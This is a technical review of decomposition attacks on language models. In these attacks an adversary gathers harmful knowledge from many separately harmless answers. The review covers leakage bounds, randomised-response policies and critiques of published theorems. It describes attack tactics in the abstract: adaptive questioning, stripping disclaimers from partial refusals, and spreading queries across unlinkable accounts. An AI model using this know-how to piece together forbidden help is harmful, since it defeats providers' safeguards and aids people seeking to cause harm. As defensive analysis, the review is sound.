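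In both the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, larger models tended to supply more useful fragments than smaller ones. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) found a similar effect of size with harmless secrets. It gave models a secret word and asked them to write stories without revealing it. The word never appeared in the stories. A second model then had to choose which of two words had been the secret. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters leaked nothing, but for models with 12 billion or more in two families, the guesses were right 83–84% of the time. If the errors fall evenly on both words, 84% accuracy amounts to about 0.37 bits per story. The secret word leaked by accident from the model's instructions, whereas the answering models in the other experiment gave out fragments in reply to the adversary's questions.

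Models that refused more often did not always leak less. Across the eight models, 89.65% of the 24,000 replies contained no refusal at all. GPT-5.2 fully refused 1.80% of its questions and partly refused 19.23%. In a partial refusal, the model declined or gave a warning but still included something useful. DeepSeek-Chat fully refused 11.07% and partly refused 4.97%. GPT-5.2 therefore refused, fully or partly, more often than DeepSeek-Chat, yet its combined answers scored higher. An adversary may only need to delete a disclaimer to use a partial refusal, whereas a full refusal leaves a gap in the information.

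Liao and colleagues account for the effect of size with a theorem. Let R* be the probability that the combined replies add up to a forbidden result when each reply comes from the training distribution, meaning the replies that a perfect imitator of the training data would give. Let R be the same probability for the deployed model. The excess loss Δ (a different quantity from uplift, despite the symbol) is the number of nats by which the deployed model predicts those replies worse than the perfect imitator does. For *k* questions asked in separate conversations,

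|R − R*| ≤ √(*k*Δ/2).

The proof starts from the fact that excess loss is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of replies. The replies are independent, so their divergences add up to *k*Δ, and combining the replies into one text cannot increase this total. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event differs between two distributions by at most the square root of half their divergence.

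In the secret code example, a perfect imitator answers all four yes/no questions correctly, so the user always finds the code and R* is 1. If the deployed model gets each answer wrong one time in ten, its excess loss is −ln 0.9, or 0.105 nats, and the bound is √(4 × 0.105/2), or 0.46. The user must therefore find the code with probability at least 0.54. The actual probability is 0.9⁴, or 0.66.

If the model is wrong four times in ten, the excess loss is 0.51 nats, *k*Δ is 2.04, and the bound is 1.01. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so the theorem no longer rules anything out, although the true probability is easy to calculate (0.13). The same happens whenever *k*Δ is 2 nats or more.

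Real replies reach that point quickly because Δ covers the whole reply. With five questions, as in the experiment, the excess loss must stay below 0.4 nats per reply. For a 100-word reply, that is 0.004 nats per word, which a language model is unlikely to achieve. A useful bound, such as one that keeps R within 0.1 of R*, would require *k*Δ to be at most 0.02 nats.

The theorem also does not imply that larger models are more dangerous, as Liao and colleagues acknowledge. A lower excess loss only forces R closer to R*, and R* could be above or below R. Safety training also deliberately moves a model away from its training data, so a larger deployed model does not necessarily have a lower excess loss on these questions.

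A smaller experiment supports the proposed mechanism more directly. Liao and colleagues trained networks on text that contained the facts behind 100 how-to instructions but never the instructions themselves. Wider networks gave the missing instructions a higher probability. These networks had only three layers, so the result shows that the effect is possible but gives little indication of its size in a commercial model.

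### Judges and known secrets

Nobody checked whether any of the combined answers to the 600 harmful aims would have worked. The judges only decided which looked more helpful. In the comparison between Qwen3-32B and GPT-5.2, at least three judges preferred the same model on 485 of the 600 aims, but all four did so on only 123. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.066.

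A result can be reliable despite a low kappa. Kappa was also low (0.146) in the comparison of the smallest Qwen3 model with the largest, although the judges were unanimous on 75.2% of the aims. Kappa discounts the agreement expected by chance, which is high when one side wins nearly every time. The ranking of the smallest and largest models is therefore fairly reliable, unlike the ranking of the strongest models.

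Scores for single answers are even less informative. When rating each combined answer by itself, each judge gave the maximum score in between 68.7% and 90.0% of its valid ratings. Even Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model, averaged 0.845 out of 1, compared with 0.980 for GPT-5.2. A model that small is unlikely to know most of what 600 harmful projects require, so the judges probably rewarded text for being specific and convincing whether or not it was correct. The study also lacks a score for what the 14-billion-parameter model could have written without help, so it compares the answering models with one another but does not measure how much any of them leaked.

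When researchers plant a secret, they know what the adversary is supposed to find. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* describes the closest experiment to the sixteen-value code. Eight leading models had to protect a secret number while answering unrelated, harmless requests, and an adversary tried to work out the number from the replies. A stronger version of the attack recovered complete Social Security numbers from an agent built like a commercial product. Both attacks targeted numbers in a model's instructions rather than expertise, so success does not show that the model could help anyone with a difficult task.

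These tests, run in April 2026, included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, both newer than any model in the three studies of harmful knowledge. The age of those studies could bias their results in either direction, because newer answering models probably supply better fragments, but an adversary using a newer open model has less to learn.

None of the three studies used a human adversary. A person might ask better questions than a small language model or give up sooner, and trials with human participants are needed to find out which. Brown and colleagues cite the man who blew up a vehicle in Las Vegas in January 2025 after asking ChatGPT a series of separate questions. The case shows that people do seek help this way, but not that the answers made a difference.

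The studies also report little about how leakage grows from one answer to the next. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) measured leakage in bits per question for seven models and found that the number of questions an attacker needs is inversely proportional to this rate. But most of those attacks aimed at a forbidden output, so they are the kind a security adversary makes.

*When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) tracked disclosures over time in systems where several AI agents exchange messages. The average number of protected values disclosed through the agents' behaviour rose from 0.020 after one turn to 0.321 after twenty. Of 311 first-time disclosures, 188 came in the second and third turns, and the study concludes that there is no evidence of sustained accumulation. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because turns 6 to 10 added 19 disclosures and turns 11 to 20 added 69, so the rate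 per turn rose from about four to about seven.

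## How leakage adds up over many answers

Two members of a committee have voted on a motion, and a provider wants to keep secret whether they voted the same way. The user thinks that each member was equally likely to vote for or against, and that neither influenced the other. The model will report either member's vote. A user who learns only one vote still has a one-half chance of guessing correctly whether the two agreed, but a user who learns both votes knows whether they did.

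Mathematicians call this relation exclusive-or. If 1 stands for a vote in favour and 0 for a vote against, the secret is 1 when the two digits differ and 0 when they match. Each answer alone leaks nothing, whether the provider measures accuracy, the log-ratio, IIL or mutual information, but the two together leak the whole secret, which is one bit. Capping the leakage from each answer, even at zero, therefore does not by itself cap the total.

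Larger secrets can behave in the same way. Suppose the model stores the code 11 as two numbers, 14 and 13, and the user knows that the code is the remainder when their sum is divided by 16. If someone picked the first number at random, each number alone is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 15, whatever the code is, but the two together give all four bits. If the code is split into ten such numbers, any nine give no information about it without the tenth. Cryptographers use this method to share a key among several people.

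Practical knowledge rarely splits so neatly, but most comparisons work a little like this. If the secret is which of two trains is faster, one train's journey time is only a hint, but both times together give the answer.

### What each answer adds

Write *S* for the secret and *Y*₁ and *Y*₂ for two answers. The leakage of both answers is the entropy of the secret before them, H(*S*), minus the average entropy after them, H(*S* | *Y*₁, *Y*₂). Subtracting and adding the entropy after the first answer alone splits this into two steps:

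I(*S*; *Y*₁, *Y*₂) = [H(*S*) − H(*S* | *Y*₁)] + [H(*S* | *Y*₁) − H(*S* | *Y*₁, *Y*₂)] = I(*S*; *Y*₁) + I(*S*; *Y*₂ | *Y*₁).

This is the chain rule for information. It holds without any assumptions and extends to any number of answers, so the total leakage is the sum of what each answer adds to the ones before it. But what an answer adds, I(*S*; *Y*₂ | *Y*₁), can differ from what it would leak alone, I(*S*; *Y*₂). In the example of the two votes, the second vote adds 1 bit but would leak 0 bits alone.

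A second use of the chain rule connects the two quantities. The information that *Y*₂ carries about the secret and the first answer together is the same in whichever order one counts it:

I(*Y*₂; *Y*₁) + I(*Y*₂; *S* | *Y*₁) = I(*Y*₂; *S*) + I(*Y*₂; *Y*₁ | *S*).

Rearranging gives

I(*S*; *Y*₂ | *Y*₁) = I(*S*; *Y*₂) + I(*Y*₁; *Y*₂ | *S*) − I(*Y*₁; *Y*₂).

So the second answer adds what it would leak alone, plus a term for dependence, minus a term for overlap. The dependence term measures how much the first answer helps to predict the second for someone who already knows the secret. The overlap term measures the same thing for someone who does not know it. Three pairs of answers show how the terms work, in bits:

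| Two answers | Leakage alone (first + second) | Dependence, given the secret | Overlap | Leakage together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two committee votes | 0 + 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two different binary digits of the code | 1 + 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| The same binary digit twice | 1 + 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

### A bound from single answers

A provider would like to test answers one at a time and still know the worst total. The alternative is to test every combination, and a list of 1,000 questions contains more than a million billion different sets of six. Glukhov and colleagues offer a bound for this purpose, Theorem 5.3 in the 2025 paper, which they adapted from privacy theory. Let ε be the most that any single answer leaks on average, for any question and any prior that the provider considers. For *k* answers, the theorem gives

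total leakage ≤ *k*ε + Σ I(*Y*ⱼ; *Y*₁, …, *Y*ⱼ₋₁ | *S*), summed over *j* = 2, …, *k*.

For mutual information, this follows from the last equation if we apply it to each answer in turn, drop the overlap (which is never negative), and replace the leakage from each answer alone with ε.

In the example of the two votes, ε is 0, so the first part of the bound is also 0. Someone who knows that the members agreed can work out the second vote from the first, so the dependence is 1 bit and accounts for all the leakage. With yes/no questions about the code, the second part is 0. Every answer is a fixed function of the code, so someone who knows the code can predict every answer and learns nothing about one from another. The bound for four questions is then 4 × 1 bit. This is exact if the questions ask for the four binary digits, but far too high if they all ask about the same digit.

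Glukhov and colleagues say the second part vanishes when the model's outputs are deterministic, or independent, once the true answer is known. To be deterministic in this sense, the replies must be determined by the forbidden answer itself. A model that always gives the same reply to the same question, as it could when reporting the committee's votes, does not automatically meet this condition. A code number determines its own digits, but a practical conclusion seldom determines the facts that support it. For example, knowing that the first train is faster does not tell anyone how long either journey takes. In the multiple-choice experiments, the larger model's replies contained a lot of detail that the correct option did not determine, so the dependence there was probably well above zero. Glukhov and colleagues did not estimate it.

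A more basic problem with the theorem is that Glukhov and colleagues state it for expected IIL, which counts only the forbidden answers, while the derivation above uses mutual information.

The chain rule still holds after this change. Suppose that only the code 11 is forbidden. Scored one at a time against the user's latest belief, the four answers that lead to it have an IIL of 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 and 1 bits. Across all sixteen possible codes, the user receives these answers with probability 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16 respectively, so each contributes 1/16 of a bit on average. The four contributions add up to 0.25 bits, which is the expected IIL of the conversation (4 bits with probability 1/16).

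The theorem's bound does not hold. Suppose a policy only answers whether the code is in a named group of eight. To a user who considers all sixteen codes equally likely, each answer has an expected IIL of 1/16 of a bit about the code 11. If the user names two groups that have only 11 in common, two "yes" answers identify it. This happens one time in sixteen, so the expected IIL is again 0.25 bits. The answers are fixed functions of the code, so the dependence is zero and the bound is 2 × 1/16, or 0.125 bits, which is half the real leakage.

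The error is in the last step of the proof, where Glukhov and colleagues drop the overlap, assuming it cannot be negative. That is true when the sum includes every value of the secret, but the overlap can be negative when the sum includes only the forbidden values. In this example it is −0.125 bits.

A provider can restore the guarantee by capping the mutual information of each answer instead. Mutual information adds up across answers, and expected IIL never exceeds it, so a limit on total mutual information also limits total expected IIL. The two overlapping groups leak 1.54 bits of mutual information, below the limit of 2. But this cap also restricts permitted answers, which IIL was meant to avoid.

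### Questions that depend on earlier answers

The theorem covers a list of questions that the user fixes in advance. Glukhov and colleagues call their bound non-adaptive because the policy cannot react to what happened in other conversations. The theorem does not cover the attack they tested, because the adversary adapted its questions to earlier answers. It asked three questions, read the replies and then wrote three more.

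Adaptive questions matter because a question that reveals little to most people can reveal a lot to the person who chooses to ask it. Asking whether the code is 11 leaks 0.34 bits to a user who knows nothing, but a full bit to one whose first three answers have narrowed the code down to 10 or 11. An adaptive user can always ask about the remaining pair, whereas a fourth question chosen in advance would usually concern the wrong pair and add only 0.125 bits on average. Counted as if the user knew nothing before each question, the four answers leak 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.34 = 3.34 bits, but the adaptive user gets all 4.

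Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, show that the total leakage in this situation is at most the sum of I(*S*; *Y*ⱼ | *X*ⱼ), where *X*ⱼ is the question that the user chose at step *j*. This holds if each answer depends only on the secret, the current question and fresh randomness. Scarlett and Cevher warn that even if all values of the secret are equally likely at the start, they may not be equally likely given the question, because the choice of question reflects what the user has already learned.

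A provider that overlooks this warning will set its limit too low. Suppose a policy only tells users whether the code is in a group of four that they name. Each answer leaks 0.81 bits to a newcomer, so the provider may expect two answers to leak at most 1.62 bits, but an adaptive user can learn 1.75 on average. The user first asks about the group 0 to 3. After a "yes", the user names a group that contains two of those four codes, and after a "no", a group of four from the remaining twelve. The second answer then leaks 0.94 bits on average, which is more than the first.

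The safe approach is to measure each answer's leakage under every belief that earlier answers could have produced, but this is very strict. If a truthful yes/no answer differs between any two codes, it leaks a full bit to someone who has narrowed the possibilities to those two and considers them equally likely. This is true whatever questions are chosen, so a provider that wants a cap below one bit has to add noise to the answers or withhold some of them at random. Differential privacy provides rules for adding up the leakage of such noisy answers.

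### From bits to numbers of questions

A leakage rate is easier to judge once it is a number of questions. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, makes the conversion. Suppose that the secret has *M* equally likely values and that the adversary's final guess is wrong with probability *P*. The answers must then have leaked at least

I ≥ (1 − *P*) log₂ *M* − 1 bits.

Scarlett and Cevher explain the idea behind it by counting the information that someone who has seen the guess still lacks. Learning whether the guess is right provides at most 1 bit. If the guess is wrong, which happens a fraction *P* of the time, learning which of the remaining values is correct provides at most log₂ *M* more bits. The rest of the information must have come from the answers.

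A secret with 2²⁰ possible values, or about a million, holds 20 bits. To guess it with at most a 10% chance of error, an adversary needs at least 0.9 × 20 − 1 = 17 bits, which takes at least 34 answers if each leaks half a bit. The formula subtracts a full bit for the uncertainty about whether the guess is right, but that uncertainty is only 0.47 bits when the guess is right 90% of the time. Using the exact figure raises the minimum to 36 answers.

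The difference matters more for small secrets. For the sixteen-value code with yes/no answers, the simple formula gives a minimum of three answers at 10% error, and the exact formula gives four. Four is correct because three answers still leave two possible codes.

These minimums assume that the leakage from separate answers adds up. If the model stores the 20-bit secret as two numbers that are each random on their own, two answers can together reveal the whole secret even though neither leaks anything alone. A limit on the size of the replies holds even in this case. A yes/no answer can carry at most one bit, so *k* of them can never leak more than *k* bits, however they depend on one another and however the user chooses the questions. This limit is of little use for ordinary text, because a reply of 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 could in principle carry about 1,300 bits.

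The minimum also falls if the adversary does not need the exact value. Scarlett and Cevher give a version of the inequality for this case, which divides the number of possible values by the number that would be close enough. If any of 1,024 neighbouring values will do, the million possibilities shrink to 1,024, and the adversary needs at least 8 bits, or 16 answers instead of 34. For many practical secrets, a rough quantity or a method that nearly works is often good enough.

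The adversary may need more than the minimum of 34 answers. For example, a policy might state the whole secret one time in forty, at random, and otherwise reply with nothing. Each answer would leak 20/40, or half a bit, on average. After 34 answers the adversary would have the secret with a probability of only 58%, and reaching 90% would take 91 answers.

The same policy shows how little protection a limit on average leakage can give. A provider would want an adversary to fail far more often than one time in ten. If it wants the adversary to fail at least nine times in ten, the exact form of Fano's inequality can guarantee this for only three answers, which leak at most 1.5 of the 20 bits. Under the one-in-forty policy, three answers already give the adversary a 7% chance of knowing all 20 bits, so this limit is less cautious than it sounds.

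### A formula that asks for too many questions

In October 2025, Kaneko and Baldwin proposed a simpler conversion in *Bits Leaked per Query*. They claimed that an adversary who is to be wrong with probability at most *P* needs at least

*N* ≥ log₂(1/*P*) / I

questions, where I is now the most that one answer leaks. They present this as a limit that no strategy can beat, and as a guide for providers deciding how much to disclose and how many questions to allow.

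To test the formula, suppose the secret is yes or no, each equally likely, and the model answers truthfully when asked. One question then leaks 1 bit and leaves no chance of error. But the formula gives a minimum of log₂ 1000, or about ten questions, for an error of 0.1%. For an error of one in a million it gives about twenty, and the minimum grows without limit as the permitted error approaches zero.

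The mistake is in the step that follows Fano's inequality. Write H for the entropy of the secret. Kaneko and Baldwin correctly begin with the fact that the uncertainty left after *N* questions is at least H − *N*I. They then argue that this remaining uncertainty must be less than log₂(1/*P*). Together, the two statements imply

*N*I ≥ H − log₂(1/*P*).

But they conclude that *N*I ≥ log₂(1/*P*), which omits H and reverses the sign of the other term. For the yes/no secret, the correct lower bound on *N*I is 1 − 9.97, or about −9 bits, which holds for any number of questions, including none.

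An earlier step in the proof has a smaller gap. The claim covers adaptive adversaries, but I is measured under the adversary's initial belief. The total can then exceed *N* times I, as in the example with the groups of four codes.

Scarlett and Cevher give the right form for a yes/no secret. The answers must leak at least 1 − h(*P*) bits, where *P* is the probability of error and h(*P*) is the entropy of an event with that probability. At 0.1% error this is 0.989 bits. The requirement approaches 1 bit as the error shrinks but never exceeds it, because the secret contains only one bit.

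The formula fails as a minimum even for noisy replies, which one could argue it is meant for, since real models do not answer perfectly. With noise, the number of questions does grow roughly in line with log(1/*P*). But if each answer is true three times in four, independently of the others, it is worth 0.19 bits, and the formula gives a minimum of 53 questions for 0.1% error. Taking the majority of 33 answers is enough, and an adversary who stops as soon as one reply leads the other by seven needs only about 14 questions on average. In this case, 53 is therefore an upper bound on the number of questions needed.

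For secrets with very many values, the formula is correct but weak. Kaneko and Baldwin also derive it from the standard form of Fano's inequality, provided that (1 − *P*) log₂ *M* − 1 is at least log₂(1/*P*). The 20-bit secret meets this condition at 10% error, and the formula gives a minimum of 7 answers where Fano's inequality gives 34. The sixteen-value code does not meet it at 0.1% error, and the formula gives a minimum of ten questions, although four are enough to find the code. A provider that relied on the formula would therefore allow too many answers about small secrets and restrict answers about large ones more than necessary.

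The experiments in *Bits Leaked per Query* do not depend on the faulty step. Kaneko and Baldwin ran three kinds of attack on seven models, whose replies disclosed either the text alone or the text with the model's reasoning, its word probabilities, or both. They used a trained network to estimate the leakage per question and compared it with the number of questions an attack needed to succeed. When the number of questions was plotted against leakage on logarithmic scales, the slope for adaptive attacks was between −1.03 and −0.97 for every model, so twice the leakage went with about half as many questions.

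This is good evidence that these attacks need fewer questions when more is disclosed, but it does not confirm the formula. Any rule that divides a fixed number of bits by the leakage per question gives a slope of −1, including Fano's inequality. The dispute is about the fixed number. To test that, Kaneko and Baldwin would have had to vary the permitted error and check whether the number of questions followed its logarithm, but they report no value for the permitted error. Most of their attacks also force a particular output, which differs from learning a fixed secret because an adversary who sees that an attempt has failed still has to try again.

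Attacks that did not use earlier replies needed far more questions. Extra disclosure could hardly help them because they did not use it, and their slopes ranged from −0.32 to 0.26. Adaptive attacks needed about a thousand questions when the model showed only its answer, about a hundred when it also showed word probabilities, and a few dozen when it showed its full reasoning. Making the models' replies less random reduced the estimated leakage and raised the number of questions needed.

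## A guarantee on expected leakage

A provider that cannot prevent all leakage can still try to keep it below a stated limit. Glukhov and colleagues define such a limit for expected IIL, the average IIL over the replies that a policy might give, and call a policy that stays within the limit an information censorship mechanism. The protection depends heavily on how the provider calculates the average. Under the calculation that Glukhov and colleagues use in their proofs, a policy that states the secret code outright can pass.

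### The definition

If a policy's replies are partly random, the same questions can lead to several different histories *h* of questions and replies. Expected IIL weights the IIL of each history by its probability:

expected IIL = Σₕ p(*h*) Σₐ p(*a* | *h*) log [ p(*a* | *h*) / p(*a*) ].

The inner sum includes only the forbidden answers *a*.

For a given harmful question, a policy is a (*k*, ε)-information censorship mechanism if

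expected IIL ≤ ε, for every prior in Φ and every set of *k* questions.

Here Φ is the set of priors that the provider considers, *k* is the number of questions a user may ask, and ε is the limit. The policy has to keep expected leakage within the limit even for the worst combination of prior and questions. This expectation is an average over replies, so a user may still learn far more than ε from a lucky reply.

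The definition covers one harmful question at a time, so a provider with a list of harmful questions needs a policy that satisfies it for each one.

### Why full disclosure scores so little

The proofs treat the user's beliefs and the policy's replies as parts of a single joint distribution. This makes p(*h*) the probability that the user would give to a history beforehand, without knowing the secret. By Bayes' rule, p(*h*) × p(*a* | *h*) equals p(*a*) × p(*h* | *a*), and the ratio of posterior to prior equals p(*h* | *a*) / p(*h*). Substituting both into the formula gives

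expected IIL = Σₐ p(*a*) × D(*a*), where D(*a*) = Σₕ p(*h* | *a*) log [ p(*h* | *a*) / p(*h*) ].

D(*a*) is a Kullback–Leibler divergence that compares the replies the policy gives when *a* is the true answer with the replies the user expects overall. It therefore measures how clearly the replies point to *a*. The formula multiplies it by the user's prior for *a*.

Suppose the provider forbids the code 11, but the policy states the code to anyone who asks. If the code is 11, the reply is certain to be "11". A user who considers all sixteen codes equally likely gives that reply a probability of 1/16. D is therefore log₂ 16 = 4 bits, and expected IIL is 1/16 × 4 = 0.25 bits. The policy passes if the limit is 0.25 bits and this user is the only one in the set.

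For a user with prior *p*, full disclosure has an expected IIL of *p* log₂(1/*p*), which is the most any policy can have when there is only one forbidden answer. The table compares this with the IIL when the forbidden answer is true and the policy states it.

| User's prior for the forbidden answer | IIL once the policy states it (bits) | Expected IIL of the policy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 |
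| 1/e, or about 0.37 | 1.44 | 0.53 |
| 1/4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1/16 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 1/150 | 7.23 | 0.05 |
| 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million | 20 | 0.00002 |

The user in the last row goes from ignorance to certainty, yet the expected IIL is almost zero. This user thinks the forbidden answer is almost certainly false, and so expects the policy to give a different, harmless answer. The average gives nearly all its weight to these harmless answers, but the provider knows the true answer and therefore knows that they will never occur.

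The highest possible score for one forbidden answer is 0.53 bits, at a prior of 1/e. Any limit above that permits every policy, however many questions are asked. A provider that chose a limit of one bit, which sounds strict, would get no protection.

Expected IIL rises as the provider forbids more answers. If the provider forbids all sixteen codes, the sixteen terms add up to 4 bits and expected IIL equals mutual information. Forbidding every answer makes sense for a puzzle in which any code is worth hiding, but less sense for dangerous knowledge, where only correct answers are harmful. In their multiple-choice experiments, Glukhov and colleagues counted only the correct option as forbidden.

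### Who has to be in the set of priors

The low score for ignorant users matters less if the set Φ also contains better-informed users, because the same policy must meet the limit for all of them. Suppose the set includes a user who has narrowed the code down to 10 or 11 and considers them equally likely. Stating the code to this user scores 0.5 bits, so a limit of 0.05 bits forbids it. The policy cannot distinguish this user from an ignorant one, so the limit prevents it from giving the code to either.

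If expected IIL is at most 0.05 bits for the user who is choosing between two codes, D is at most 0.1 bits. By Pinsker's inequality, one answer can then raise the user's chance of guessing correctly from 50% to at most 69%.

Listing only novices in the set would make the guarantee nearly worthless, even for a provider that worries mainly about novices, because the protection against novices comes from including people who know more. People who are almost sure of a wrong code, such as the user with a prior of 1/150 in the table, have little effect on the limit, even though they would learn the most from the true code.

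### Averaging over what the model really returns

The written definition also allows a different average, in which each reply is drawn from the policy applied to the actual model, which has the information that the code is 11. If p(*h*) is the probability of a history given the true answer, stating the code scores 4 bits for the user who considered sixteen codes equally likely and 20 bits for the user who gave 11 one chance in a million, as the middle column of the table shows. We can call this the provider's average, because it uses what the provider knows, and call the one in the proofs the user's average.

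The provider's average is much closer to what a provider would want to limit, and also closer to what the experiments measured. In the October 2024 version, Glukhov and colleagues estimated the mean IIL on 35 biology questions at 0.95 with one small model as the adversary and 0.59 with another (standard errors 0.22 and 0.09). Both figures are above 0.53 bits, the most any policy could score by the user's average. If the figures are in nats, that maximum is 0.37. The guarantee and the experiments therefore concern different quantities, although the formula looks the same.

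Switching to the provider's average would break some of the proofs. Expected IIL still cannot be negative when the only forbidden answer is the true one. But the chain rule fails, which is why the four answers that lead to the code 11, scored one at a time, added up to 1.875 bits instead of 4. The chain rule's proof requires that the next answer will not, on average, change the user's belief in 11. This is true under the user's own probabilities, but if the code really is 11, truthful answers tend to raise that belief.

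The composition bound can be too low by half even with the user's average, and here it is further off. Each of the four answers has an IIL of 0.125 bits for a user who has heard none of the others, and the dependence between them is zero, so the bound is 0.5 bits. The actual leakage is 4 bits, eight times the bound. Providers currently have to choose between an average for which leakage adds up across answers and one that measures the right quantity.

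### Answering at random

Glukhov and colleagues also describe a policy that meets their definition for a single question. They adapted it from a survey method, published by Mangat in 1994, that protects people who answer sensitive questions by adding chance to their responses. With probability *t*, the randomised response policy returns the model's reply. Otherwise it returns a safe string, such as an empty reply, which they assume leaks nothing. Expected IIL then falls to a fraction *t* of what it was, so it is enough to set

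*t* = min(ε / *L*, 1),

where *L* is the highest expected IIL that any one question could have without the policy, for any prior in the set. This proof works with either average, because it only needs the leakage to shrink in proportion to the probability of a real reply.

Suppose the limit for the code is 0.05 bits and the set contains only the user who considers all sixteen codes equally likely. By the user's average, *L* is 0.25 bits, so *t* is 0.05/0.25, or 0.2, and the policy states the code to one user in five.

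A user who gets an empty reply can ask again. If the policy makes a fresh random choice each time, the chance of at least one real answer in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. This does not breach the guarantee, which was for one question. The table shows how the result depends on the provider's choices, with the limit always at 0.05 bits:

| Average | Priors in the set | *L* (bits) | *t* | Chance of a real answer in ten attempts |
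|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's | 2⁻²⁰ only | 0.00002 | 1 | 100% |
| User's | 1/16 only | 0.25 | 0.2 | 89% |
| User's | Every possible prior | 0.53 | 0.094 | 63% |
| Provider's | 1/16 only | 4 | 0.0125 | 12% |
| Provider's | Every prior of at least 1/160 | 7.32 | 0.0068 | 7% |

Including every possible prior cuts *t* by only about half compared with the single user at 1/16. A rich set rules out a policy that always states the code, but still allows one that states it to about one user in eleven. The provider's average is far stricter. Without a minimum prior, *L* would have no upper limit, so *t* would be 0 and the policy would never answer. The last row uses the minimum that follows from the rule of Clarkson and colleagues with a fraction of one tenth.

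To keep expected IIL at 0.05 bits over ten attempts, by the user's average and with a prior of 1/16, the provider would have to lower *t* from 0.2 to 0.022. Users with innocent questions would then get a real reply about one time in 45. *A False Sense of Safety* (2024), the first version of the work, acknowledged that controlling leakage over many interactions requires a much lower ε and makes the replies less useful. The paper's bound grows linearly with the number of attempts, although the leakage itself levels off. With *t* at 0.2, expected IIL is 0.22 bits after ten attempts and cannot exceed 0.25 bits after any number of attempts.

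The provider could instead make the random choice once for each question and remember it. Repeating the question would then reveal nothing new, but rewording it might, so the policy would have to treat every rewording as the same question.

### Finding the worst question

To calculate *t*, the provider also needs to know *L*, which is a maximum over everything a user might type. Suppose the provider believes that the model only answers yes/no questions that split the codes into two groups of eight. Each such answer has an expected IIL of 1/16 of a bit by the user's average, so the provider sets *t* to 0.8. If some unusual wording makes the model state the code, the expected IIL is actually 0.8 × 0.25, or 0.2 bits, which is four times the limit.

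*A False Sense of Safety* suggests the sum of −*p* log *p* over the forbidden answers as a cautious substitute for *L*. This sum is never too low by the user's average. It is 0.25 bits for the code, the same as for full disclosure, so *t* would be 0.2. If the model answers only yes/no questions, the provider then withholds 80% of the replies when withholding 20% would have been enough. The substitute is not safe by the provider's average, because stating the code leaks 4 bits.

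There is probably no efficient general way to find the worst question. In *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, Feng and Stiller (2026) studied a simpler problem, in which a single prompt leaks if the model's output contains protected content. Once someone has found a prompt that leaks, the leak is easy to check. Certifying that no prompt leaks is co-NP-complete, even for a model that always gives the same reply to the same prompt. So some safe models have no short proof of safety that a computer can check quickly, unless the problem classes NP and co-NP are the same, which most computer scientists believe they are not. Certifying a limit on the probability of a leak is at least as hard.

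These results concern the worst case, so a particular model may be easier to certify. Feng and Stiller found an efficient method for some very restricted networks, in which only the last layer combines information from the whole prompt. But the problem is already hard for networks with two such layers. Expected IIL also involves the user's beliefs and several answers at once, which is unlikely to make certification easier.

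Testing a sample of prompts is a poor substitute. Feng and Stiller planted secrets in models and recorded the replies to all 4,096 prompts in a fixed set. In 30 cases, at least one prompt revealed the secret. On average, a random sample of 256 prompts would have missed every leak in 41% of those cases. An auditor who relied on such a sample would have set *L* to zero in the cases it missed and let the model answer freely.

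### What an average permits

Randomised response meets its limit by disclosing everything to a few people, but another policy can reach the same score by telling everybody a little. For example, a policy that answers only whether the code is 8 or more, and answers wrongly about 3% of the time, also has an expected IIL of 0.05 bits about the code 11, by the user's average.

If the code opens a lock that allows one attempt, the two policies differ a lot. Under randomised response with *t* at 0.2, one user in five knows the code and the others have to guess, so the overall chance of opening the lock is 25%. With the noisy hint, the chance is 12% and no user is ever sure of the code. The provider's average does differ between the two, at 0.8 bits for randomised response and 0.11 bits for the hint.

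However, the provider's average can also hide rare disclosures. If the policy that stated a 20-bit secret one time in 40 did so one time in 400 instead, its average leakage would be only 0.05 bits. But if a million people each asked once, about 2,500 would learn the secret. If one person could cause the harm alone, the first of those disclosures may matter more than the average.

A provider can avoid this by limiting what each possible reply leaks. *Information Leakage Envelopes* (2026) calculates such limits for a different kind of randomised response, which sometimes gives a false value instead of staying silent. Suppose a reply states the true code with a probability of 0.25 and each of the other fifteen with a probability of 0.05. For a user who starts with sixteen equally likely codes, every reply leaks log₂(0.25 × 16), or 2 bits, because it raises the probability of the stated code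 from 1/16 to 1/4. The user's chance of opening the lock is 25%, the same as under the policy of Glukhov and colleagues, but no reply makes the user certain of the code.

The limit still depends on the prior. For a user who is 90% sure that the code is 3, the reply "3" leaks only 0.12 bits, while the reply "11" leaks 2.3. The study also allows a limit to be exceeded with a small probability δ. For this user, the limit has to stay at 2.3 bits until δ is larger than 5.1%, the probability of the rarest reply.

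Stating false values has a serious drawback, since three replies in four are wrong. It also doesn't protect against repeated questions. If the policy makes a new random choice each time, the true code will come up about five times as often as any other, and a user who asks enough times will notice.

### Later work on such guarantees

The randomised response policy has remained theoretical. Glukhov and colleagues presented it in the main text of their paper in October 2024, moved it to an appendix in 2025, and did not run it on a language model in either version. Later researchers have mostly given reasons for wanting such a guarantee, or for doubting that it would be practical for a provider.

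*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* belongs to the first group. Because harmless outputs leaked the secrets in its tests, the study concludes that information-theoretic guarantees on how a model generates text may be necessary. The evidence supports this cautious conclusion, but the study does not include a mechanism for providing such guarantees. Despite its name, the "leakage budget" in *Bits Leaked per Query* measures information about whether an attack has succeeded, so keeping it low does not limit what a user learns about a forbidden answer.

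The strongest reason for doubt comes from *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's model, attackers spread their questions over accounts that the provider cannot connect, and ask for things that ordinary users also request. The defender has every advantage except knowing who combines the answers: it remembers all past requests and knows exactly what each one provides. Even so, if the defender may refuse only a small, fixed share of the ordinary requests, the attacker's chance of success approaches certainty as the number of retries grows.

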